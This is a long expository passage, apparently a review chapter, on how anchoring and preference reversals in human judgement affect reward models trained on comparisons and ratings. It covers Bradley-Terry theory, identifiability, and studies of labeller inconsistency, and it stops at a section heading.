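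Kahneman and colleagues report a similar reversal in punitive damages. They gave 114 people who were eligible for jury service one or both of two cases. In one, a child suffered a serious injury because of a flawed safety cap, and the court had awarded $500,000 in compensation. In the other, a business fraud had led to $10 million in compensation. These were the median punitive awards:

| Case | Judged alone | Judged together |
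|---|---|---|
| Injury to a child | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Business fraud | $5 million | $0.5 million |

Of the people who judged both cases, 75 percent punished the injury more heavily than the fraud. Most of the change came from the fraud case, where the median award fell by 90 percent.

Kahneman and colleagues think large compensation acts as an anchor for punitive damages. In the classroom experiment, each student had the same anchor for all products, but here each case had its own. If the $10 million raised awards for the fraud, an anchor contributed to the order of the cases judged alone. It was probably not the only cause, since the team found similar effects in ratings of outrage and of how much punishment people wanted. Someone who reads only about a fraud may compare it with other financial wrongs and find it serious, but it seems less serious when compared with a child's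 injury.

Kahneman and colleagues point out that people call an eagle big and a subcompact car small, even though nobody thinks the eagle is larger, because they compare each with others of its kind. Similarly, someone who rates a threat to coral reefs as important may mean only that it is important for an environmental problem. To test whether such comparisons affect more than word use, the team asked residents of Austin, Texas, about damage to coral reefs and about multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Some people rated how satisfying it would be to contribute to a solution, and others said how much they would pay.

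| Answer | When seen | Coral reefs | Myeloma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 0 to 6 | First | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Satisfaction, 0 to 6 | Second | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Willingness to pay | First | $45 | $69 |
| Willingness to pay | Second | $59 | $109 |

The order reversed in the ratings but not in the payments. Myeloma drew more money than the reefs even when people had seen no other problem, and its lead grew from $24 to $50 when they had already considered the other one. Kahneman and colleagues argue that because a dollar means the same for reefs as for cancer, the change in payments shows that people's valuations changed and not just their language. This is plausible, but the payments show only that the gap widened. The evidence of a reversed order for this pair comes from the ratings, and people may have read the rating scale differently for each problem.

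Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found reversals between payments and choices. They used seven pairs of problems, each with one environmental problem and one public health problem. Some participants said how much they would pay for solutions to these and other problems, considering each one independently. Of those who named different amounts for the two problems in a pair, 41 percent on average offered more for the health problem. Other participants chose which of the two programmes to keep if there was money for only one, and 66 percent of the responses favoured health. The difference between payments and choices was significant for every pair.

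In five further pairs, both problems came from the same category, and the shares favouring each problem were similar for payments and choices. People can therefore judge two problems separately and still rank them much as they would side by side, if both problems bring the same standard to mind.

Kahneman and colleagues think choices are the better guide when the two methods disagree, because people take more into account. They add that the comparison should be broad and that someone impartial should select it. This matters because whoever picks the options affects the answer. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* offers a theory in which prices can be the steadier measure. A person who prices an apartment may think of what similar apartments cost, so the other apartments on her list affect her price less. This should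 hold mainly for attributes that track the market price, such as floor area. Many people know roughly what an extra bedroom costs, but no such market exists for reefs or cancers.

### The Tom Sawyer experiments

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and persuades his friends that it is a privilege, so they pay him to let them do it. Ariely and colleagues named their 2005 paper after the episode because they wanted to know whether people can tell if an experience is good or bad for them. The sign of a valuation, whether someone would pay for a thing or want payment to put up with it, seems more basic than its level.

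At Berkeley, 146 students learned that Ariely, their professor, would read from Walt Whitman's poems for 15 minutes. The experimenters asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. Only 3 percent of the first group would pay, while 59 percent of the second would come for the money. The experimenters then told everyone that the reading would be free. Of the students first asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to know when and where it would be, compared with 8 percent of those first asked about being paid.

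A larger class at MIT first answered a similar question about ten minutes of poetry and $10, and then put a value on one, three and six minutes. On average, students who had considered paying offered money, and students who had considered receiving money asked for it. Ariely and colleagues report that both groups named larger sums for longer readings. The same students then answered questions about taking part in a study of decision-making, but those who had considered paying for poetry now considered receiving money, and vice versa. The opening question again determined whether students offered money or asked for it. Each group put a positive value on one activity and a negative value on the other, so the difference can't simply be that one group enjoyed such things and the other didn't.

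However, the later questions probably helped produce this result. The experimenters asked one group for the least they would accept to hear the poetry, and a student who would happily have paid had no natural way to say so. The sums also look more coherent than the preferences behind them. Both groups gave larger sums for longer readings, but they ranked the readings in opposite orders, since a student who pays more for six minutes than for one prefers the longer reading, while a student who wants more compensation for six minutes prefers the shorter one.

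The last experiment dealt with the problem of the later questions. Another MIT class heard Ariely read for a minute, so they had some idea of what they were valuing. Their form included both opening questions, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one to answer and the amount in it, so everyone could see that the assignment was arbitrary. Both groups then filled in the same list, saying whether they would attend at each price from receiving $10 to paying $10.

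| Opening question | Students | Would attend for free | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you attend for a payment? | 46 | 9% | −$4.46 |
| Would you pay to attend? | 35 | 49% | −$1.13 |

The questions about value were now identical, so their wording can't explain the difference. Students also couldn't reasonably have taken the opening question as a sign of the reading's quality, because they could see the alternative on the same page. But the opening question may still have directed their thoughts. Someone wondering whether to pay for a reading probably thinks of what she might enjoy about it, while someone wondering how much to charge thinks of the boredom.

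The average value was negative in both groups, so the typical student saw the experience as bad whichever question they were asked. The question did change the sign of the value for a large minority, about 40 percent if we compare the shares who would attend for free. The size of the digit had no effect once Ariely and colleagues controlled for the question. This is surprising given the results for wine and noise, although amounts of $0 to $9 left little room for an effect.

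Ariely and colleagues say that they deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and that other experiences are clearly good or bad. For example, probably no question would make people pay to hear the scream from the noise experiments. The same team ran all three experiments, so an independent replication would be more useful than a fourth experiment of their own.

### When order holds

These results mostly suggest that people's rankings are most stable when the options differ in one directly comparable attribute, such as the length of a noise. Rankings are least stable when attributes conflict, as the chance and the prize do in the bets, or when people judge each option separately, as with the dictionaries. Listing the reversals together makes them seem more common than they are.

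Kahneman and Ritov's larger study covered 37 public issues and 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor answered in one of four ways, by naming a payment, saying how strongly they supported a policy, rating a problem's importance or predicting how satisfying a contribution would be. Kahneman and colleagues report that the four measures ranked the issues similarly, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

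The correlation between payments and political support was 0.84. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the two measures ordered about 18 percent of pairs of issues differently. But Kahneman and Ritov estimated the reliability of the payment ranking at only 0.87, so asking for payments twice would reorder about 16 percent of pairs by chance, and changing the type of answer added little to that. The correlation between payments and importance was 0.76, which puts about 22 percent of pairs in a different order. These are averages over many people, who may individually have been less consistent, but they suggest that a ranking of varied options can stay mostly stable when the elicitation changes, even if some carefully chosen pairs reverse.

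Judging options separately does less harm when people apply the same standard to each, as they seem to have done for problems within a category. Even when people see conflicting options side by side, how they order them still depends on the wording of the question. People asked to choose the product they like tend to pick pleasant things such as chocolate, while people asked to choose the one they would pay more for tend to pick useful things such as toilet paper. Both groups compare the products directly, but in different respects.

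The poetry reading is a different kind of exception. Its versions differed only in length, which is easy to compare, yet the students still ranked them in opposite orders. A single comparable attribute is enough for a stable order only if people already know whether they want more or less of it.

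## Theory: which features of preference a reward model can learn from comparisons

A labeller who chooses between two replies doesn't give a number, so there is no number for an anchor to distort. But a choice conveys less than a number, because it shows the developers only which reply she prefers. They have to infer everything else, such as how much better it is, by combining her choice with many others.

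### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply to a prompt has a score, and that people are more likely to choose a reply the further its score is above the other's. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of replies *a* and *b*, the probability that a labeller chooses *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))]

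Dividing the top and bottom of the first expression by exp(*r*(*a*)) gives the second. It is the logistic function of the gap *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*), an S-shaped curve that gives 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when *a* is one point ahead and 88 percent when *a* is two points ahead.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose *a* and 1.31 when she chose *b*. Lambert points out that this loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

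Adding a constant *c* to both scores therefore does not change the predicted choices, because (*r*(*a*) + *c*) − (*r*(*b*) + *c*) = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. Labellers normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons give no information about the absolute level of scores, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts choices it was not trained on, among other tests.

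Comparisons work well for people whose absolute values are arbitrary. If an anchor adds the same amount to a labeller's value for both replies, or triples both values, she still prefers the same reply. An anchor can reverse her choice only if it affects one reply more than the other. This might have happened when Yoon and colleagues had students draw a new card as the anchor for each product.

### What the size of a score gap means

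Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Solving the formula for the gap gives

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = log[P / (1 − P)]

If three in four labellers choose *a*, the gap in scores is log 3, or about 1.1. Doubling all the scores makes the gap 2.2, which predicts that nine in ten will choose *a*. If labellers still split three to one, the doubled scores fit the data worse. The data therefore determine the scale of the scores through how often labellers disagree.

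*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the formula as a random utility model. Each reply has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the labeller picks the reply with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the model gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 2.2 therefore means that the difference in value is large compared with the randomness in people's choices, not that it is large in dollars or satisfaction.

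As a result, people who make mistakes reveal more about their values than people who never do, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Someone who never errs always chooses the better reply, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices reveal only an order. If she instead errs more often when the replies are close in value, her choices also reveal how close they are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

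The assumption about noise is doubtful because people may agree on which reply is better when the difference is obvious but unimportant. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases in which nearly everyone would choose the same reply. In one, the rejected reply has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other, it contains dangerous medical advice. The medical error matters far more, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward gap to both cases because people agree equally often.

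The formula also gives the same gap for two kinds of disagreement. If every labeller leans slightly towards *a* and picks it six times in ten, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.4. The gap is also 0.4 if 60 percent of labellers are certain that *a* is better and 40 percent are certain that *b* is. In the second case every labeller has a strong preference, so the small gap does not match any individual's preference.

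Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, so developers rarely observe how often people disagree about a particular pair. Taken alone, one choice of *a* fits best with an infinitely large gap, because widening the gap always makes that choice more probable. The reward model therefore has to estimate the rate of disagreement from similar pairs. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once, to keep the network from fitting individual choices too closely. The size of the gaps thus depends partly on how the network generalises and on when training stops.

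Collecting other evidence of how strong a preference is can improve the estimates. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time people take to answer, because faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. Some people are quick at everything, so the method ranks response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one labeller. In simulations with known true values, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model using 61 to 83 percent as much data. A sensible way to use anchored prices is similar, ignoring each person's overall level and keeping the order of her own answers.

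### From scores to a trained language model

When developers train a language model on these scores, they usually also penalise it for drifting away from the starting model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, because it might otherwise exploit flaws in the scores. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to a prompt, and π(*y*) the probability that the trained model does. Training tries to maximise

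average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

where both averages are over the trained model's replies. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise, and β determines how heavily it counts.

The best possible trained model has a simple form:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π\* is the best choice, we can solve the formula for the score, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*, and substitute this into the quantity that training maximises. The result is β log *Z* minus β times the average of log[π(*y*) / π\*(*y*)]. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The average is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

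Adding *c* to every score for a prompt multiplies each exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and *Z* by exp(*c*/β), so the factor cancels. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined therefore doesn't affect the trained model.

The scale of the scores doesn't cancel. Suppose that the starting model gives reply *a* 10 percent of the time and reply *b* 90 percent of the time, and that labellers prefer *a* three to one. The gap between the two scores is then 1.1. With β = 1, the trained model gives *a* 25 percent of the time. If the scores double, it gives *a* 50 percent of the time. Halving β has the same effect. With the original scores and β = 0.1, it gives *a* more than 99.9 percent of the time.

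Developers can adjust β to compensate if all the scores are too large or too small by the same factor, but not if they are too large for one prompt and too small for another. If people agree nine to one about a spelling mistake and three to one about a medical question, training will favor the preferred answer more strongly for the spelling mistake.

### Pooling ratings from two people

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by asking for ratings, which contain information about levels, but the levels may come from the rater. Suppose two people rate replies to the same prompt from 1 to 10, and the second has a higher anchor. Replies A and C are equally good, and so are B and D.

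| Reply | Rater | Actual quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Worse | 3 |
| B | First | Better | 4 |
| C | Second | Worse | 7 |
| D | Second | Better | 8 |

Each rater puts her own two replies in the right order, one point apart. But someone who pools the ratings will conclude that C, rated 7, is much better than B, rated 4, when in fact B is better.

Such errors can average out if many people rate each reply and their anchors are unrelated to what they are rating. But if one team of raters starts from a high anchor and happens to handle all the medical questions, the errors remain, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give medical replies higher scores.

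Subtracting each rater's average removes the problem, because both pairs of ratings become −0.5 and +0.5. But this works only because the two raters saw equally good replies. If C and D had been four points better than A and B, the subtraction would have erased that difference.

Comparisons have the same weakness. From these two people, a reward model learns that B beats A and that D beats C. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit these comparisons, but scores of 0, 1, 50 and 51 fit them equally well. The data no longer favor C over B, but they don't show which of the two should score higher.

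Labellers have to compare replies across the two pairs to link them. If they split evenly between B and D, the model can give those two the same score and work out the other two scores from the gaps within each pair. A single choice of B over C helps less, because it shows only that C's score probably isn't far above B's. In a large collection, every reply needs a chain of comparisons connecting it to the others.

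In practice, a reward model also scores replies that no chain of comparisons connects, because it applies the same network to all of them. If C resembles A, it will probably get a similar score. That score may well be right, but it comes from how the network generalises, and no labeller has confirmed it.

### Reward functions that the data cannot distinguish

Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of possible values. Skalse and colleagues work out these sets for many kinds of data about rewards. They then ask whether the remaining uncertainty matters for a given use. It doesn't if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

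They study sequences of many actions, but a language model's reply to one prompt can be treated as a single action. For this simple case, their results and the formulas above give the following:

| Data or use | Changes to the scores that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of choices, with Bradley-Terry noise | Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt |
| Choices without any errors | Anything that keeps the order of the replies to each prompt |
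| Training with the penalty for drift | Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt |
| Always giving the highest-scoring reply | Anything that keeps the same reply on top |

The first and third rows match, so if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them, comparisons provide everything penalised training needs. Choices without errors don't provide enough, because they don't determine how far to move from the starting model towards the better reply.

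The last row tolerates the most errors, which makes it a poor test of a reward model. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C. A system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B will still choose A, so nobody notices the mistake. If A later becomes unavailable, the system will choose C, the user's least preferred option. The same could happen to a language model if its developers prohibit the kind of reply that used to score highest.

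Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training anything on them. Their method first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as added constants. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a broad sample of situations and converts ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a user can lose when a system pursues one reward function instead of the other, provided the sample covers the situations the system will reach. But the limit also depends on how large the rewards are. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible outcomes.

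A correlation also ignores scale. Two reward models whose scores differ only by a factor of ten are at distance zero, although using them to train language models with the same β would produce different results. To judge whether two reward models are interchangeable, a developer first has to decide whether scale matters for the intended use.

### Exchange rates within a prompt

Labellers often have to choose between a more helpful reply and a more cautious one. Suppose a reply's score is *h* times its helpfulness plus *c* times its caution. If reply *a* has two more points of helpfulness than reply *b* and one point less of caution, the gap between their scores is 2*h* − *c*. If labellers split evenly between two such replies, the gap is zero and *c* equals 2*h*, so they treat a point of caution as worth two points of helpfulness.

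A reward model can learn this exchange rate only from pairs in which both attributes differ, or from a mix of pairs that differ in one and pairs that differ in the other. Liu, Shi and Sun show that comparisons identify only the weights that affect score differences. If the two replies in every pair are equally cautious, caution doesn't affect any score difference, and any value of *c* fits the data.

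With enough varied pairs, the model can learn an exchange rate, but it will be the rate people used while answering. Suppose labellers who have just read a harmful reply require four points of helpfulness for each point of caution they give up, while others require two. Both groups prefer more helpfulness and more caution, and the Bradley-Terry formula may fit each group well. A model trained on either group will learn that group's rate, and a model trained on both will probably learn something in between.

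An anchor that shifts levels cancels out of a comparison, but comparisons measure exchange rates, so any anchor that shifts those becomes part of the reward model's scores. In the trades between noise and vinegar, an anchor roughly doubled the rate at which people exchanged one for the other, while their choices stayed orderly.

### Trade-offs across prompts

Changing a language model to improve one reply can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a training run on comparisons. The average loss fell, but for 27 percent of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Training therefore makes trade-offs between prompts, even though no labeller has said which prompt matters more.

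Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably make trade-offs between prompts correctly from only a record of which reply is better. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on the first prompt and the second model better on the second. Two developers agree about which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method must select the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

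This proof applies to choices recorded only as wins. The frequency of disagreement could in principle supply the missing information, but only if a one-point gap matters equally for every prompt. The spelling and medical examples make that hard to believe.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how large the resulting mistakes can be. The example below is modeled on one from the paper, with invented labels and numbers. In it, a language model can't tell three questions apart, so it has to use the same approach for all of them.

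| Approach | First harmless question | Second harmless question | Dangerous question | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Answer with warnings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Answering with warnings has the highest total value, but it is not the best approach to any single question. If labellers compare every pair of approaches on every question, plain answers win four comparisons, answers with warnings win three and refusals win two. Zhao and colleagues explain that standard training on comparisons amounts to counting these wins, so it selects plain answers.

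A different way of counting wouldn't solve the problem. If answers with warnings were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, all nine comparisons would come out the same, but plain answers would be the best approach. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting model and any training method, unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a result far below the best available for some values. The shortfall can be a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches the model can use. This is a worst case, so typical training may fall short by less.

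Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for a number. For over 25,000 pairs of replies, they asked how much a labeller would pay to go from one reply to the other, then divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This design removes two possible effects of an anchor. An amount added to the value of both replies cancels because the labeller prices only the difference. A factor that multiplies all of one labeller's amounts also multiplies their standard deviation, so the division removes it.

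Neither step would remove scope insensitivity or an anchor that changes from one question to the next. If a labeller would pay about the same to correct a minor medical error as a fatal one, the amount doesn't measure importance, which is what the developers wanted from it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the difference between a labeller who cares deeply about the replies and one who hardly cares.

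Even so, the amounts seem to contain useful information. In one test, labellers judged two language models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model they preferred, or one they liked equally well, in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. In a larger test on real chatbot conversations, both methods favoured the preferred reply in about 51 percent of new pairs. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the stated amounts, training on the amounts scored 57 percent, compared with 53 percent for training on choices alone. It did worse on pairs that differed in style. This would be expected if the amounts changed which improvements training prioritised without making it more accurate overall.

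### Decisions that need a zero point

Some decisions depend on whether a reply is good enough, not on which of two replies is better. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 5 and 4, and two poems −1 and −2. Both medical answers may be dangerous and both poems delightful, because the constant added to each prompt's scores is arbitrary. A rule that shows users only replies with positive scores would then show the dangerous answers and block the poems.

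Developers can solve part of this problem by including a refusal among the replies that labellers compare. The refusal and the answers share a prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Skalse and colleagues similarly find that comparisons can determine a reward function much more fully when one option is an empty sequence of actions, which has a total reward of zero by definition. A refusal need not be worth zero, but deciding whether to answer only requires knowing whether an answer is better than refusing.

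Other decisions require scores with a common zero point across prompts. A company that can check only 100 answers a day might want to check the worst ones. Scores from ordinary comparisons can't identify them, because each prompt's scores have their own undetermined constant. To link the scores, labellers would have to compare answers to different prompts, which is an odd task. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between sequences with different starting points leave only one constant undetermined, which is the same everywhere.

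Including a refusal helps only if people know whether they would rather have an answer than none. The students asked about a poetry reading often didn't know whether they wanted to attend. For many, willingness to go for free depended on whether the experimenters had first asked them about paying or about being paid. A reward model trained on choices like theirs would have a zero point, but the opening question would partly determine where it fell.

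## Evidence from the human feedback used to train language models

A reward model gets contradictory data when a labeller picks one reply today and the other tomorrow, or when two labellers with stable preferences disagree. Developers usually collect one judgement per pair, so the two cases look alike in the data. But each stable labeller has a preference that a model could get right or wrong, while the inconsistent labeller may have none. Telling the cases apart requires showing the same pair to the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this rarely happens in the datasets developers use most.

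### Repeating a choice after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small test of this kind. A language model answered questions from each participant's ChatGPT history twice, once with access to personal facts about the participant and once without. The participant then said which reply was better, and whether it was much or only slightly better. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

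| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Random choices would have given 50 percent, or somewhat less because people could also answer that the replies were about the same. The participants therefore kept some of their order of preference over three days, but not much of it. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 77 percent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

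The participants judged answers to their own questions, so they had as much reason as anyone to know what they wanted. But the choices were hard. The same language model wrote both replies, and neither kind was clearly more popular in the full study. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised reply 39 percent of the time and the other 42 percent.

The repeat rate also limits how often any reward model can match recorded choices. Suppose each person has a fixed preference in every pair, and each of her answers independently matches it with probability *q*. Her two answers agree when both match or neither does, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A repeat rate of 0.68 gives *q* = 0.8, so a reward model that predicted every preference correctly would still fail to match one in five recorded choices.

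The same 68 percent would result if people had firm preferences in 36 percent of the pairs and guessed in the rest. A perfect model would then match only 68 percent of their choices, and in most pairs there would be no preference for it to miss. Asking people about each pair twice can't distinguish these explanations, but asking ten times could, if they didn't remember their earlier answers.

For strong preferences, the same calculation gives a best possible score of between 74 and 85 percent. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences of people it had not been trained on. It may be close to the best possible score, or it may still be wrong about one in six or so of these preferences.

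### The position of the replies

The order in which replies are shown seems to affect annotators' choices less than the passage of three days does. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human judgements, reports that annotators favoured the second reply over the first by 5.1 percentage points. If order caused the whole gap, it changed about one choice in 40. It may have caused less, because stronger language models may have written more of the second replies.

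*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in several languages, tested whether the order of replies affects human judgments by repeating 10 percent of its comparisons with the two replies swapped. The verdict stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time on average. This measures one person's consistency only if the same annotator judged both versions. If different annotators did, it also shows that they agreed with one another.

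The difference between 90 and 68 percent probably has more to do with the replies than with the people. Annotators in *PARIKSHA* sometimes compared replies that contained gibberish or invented facts, and such replies are easy to reject. Someone deciding whether she likes a chatbot to mention her job has no such defect to guide her choice.

### Choices that people do not recognise as reversed

In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), many people defended a choice they had not made. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

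One participant had chosen a reply saying that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. After the swap, the page showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

A person can have a preference and still fail to notice a swap. The page showed one reply without its label, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Anyone who had suspicions but kept quiet counted as not noticing. Some explanations fitted the reply the person had originally chosen. Wu does not report whether people would have made the same choice again, which matters more for a reward model. The experiment does show that a labeller's explanation is weak evidence that she had a reason when she chose.

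Wu cites earlier research in which people who had accepted a face they did not choose as their own choice tended to prefer that face later. If accepting a choice as one's own can create a preference, some of the consistency in a repeat test may come from having given the first answer.

### What inconsistent choices do to a reward model

Suppose three in four labellers prefer reply *a*, and one in five recorded choices then flips at random. Reply *a* wins with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and it stays ahead as long as fewer than half the choices flip. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores falls from 1.1 to 0.6. With enough data, random inconsistency therefore shrinks the gaps between scores before it changes their order.

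Wu found the same pattern after flipping labels in a public dataset and training two reward models on it. Flipping 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap between scores in the smaller model, and flipping 33 percent halved it in the larger one. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy in predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which developers would probably overlook. The real error rates were higher, because the original labels already contained annotators' mistakes.

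Flips did much more harm when concentrated in close pairs. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the models lost nearly all of what they had learned when the closest pairs were reversed, but kept most of it when the clearest pairs were reversed. This is worrying because people probably waver most on close pairs. However, someone who guesses gets about half of them right, so ordinary wavering should do less harm than reversing them all.

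### Levels in repeated ratings

The best evidence on levels comes from people who rated nearly the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for such cases. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20 percent). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 similar pairs (36 percent).

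Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats. One person gave the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and concluded that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion to report. But they had selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. A person could also be unsure what score to give a greeting but certain that it is better than an insult.

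PluriHarms allows a rough comparison of how stable the levels and the order of harm ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests with the same meaning and four in which, in their view, one request was clearly more harmful. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent requests were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. For the other four pairs, people rated the less harmful request as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9 percent of cases. Order seems to have been more stable than level, although the thresholds differ and there were only seven pairs of requests.

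Annotators whose ratings were less consistent also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. But the scale may explain part of the link. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for inconsistency may partly remove people who use lower numbers.

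### Ratings against comparisons

People's preferences between bets can reverse when the question is asked differently, so rating chatbot replies may also rank them differently than comparing them does. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of replies. One group of 13 people rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the replies in pairs. For each pair, the researchers combined three people's answers under each method.

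| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, comparison favoured one reply | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, ratings favoured one reply | 17.5% |
| Each method favoured a different reply | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the methods disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs. Most of these disagreements involve a tie under one method, which can happen just because a seven-point scale is too coarse to separate two similar replies. When neither method produced a tie, they disagreed about which reply was better in 34 percent of cases.

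That is still a lot of reversals, but different people used each method, so the figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings matched the comparisons 63.1 percent of the time, about as well as one more person's comparisons did. An average of three ratings should be less noisy than one person's choice, so the difference in method may still have had some effect, but the experiment gives little evidence of one.

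In a further test, people saw both replies together and rated each one. The rankings from these ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings in 58 percent of cases, about as often as the comparisons had. Seeing replies side by side may change people's standards, as it did for the second-hand dictionaries, or any two rounds of judgements might have differed this much. Finding out would have required repeating the separate ratings with new people.

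Whether people rated replies or compared them affected which language model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. They then measured how much more often the selected replies beat an older model's than randomly picked replies did. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons added 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings added 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

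*HelpSteer2-Preference*, a later study, reports much closer agreement between ratings and comparisons. The difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with how strongly people preferred one to the other. When two replies had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. The ratings seem to have missed small differences without contradicting the comparisons. Neither study shows how often one person's ranking of two replies reverses when the method changes.

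### Changing the question or the training

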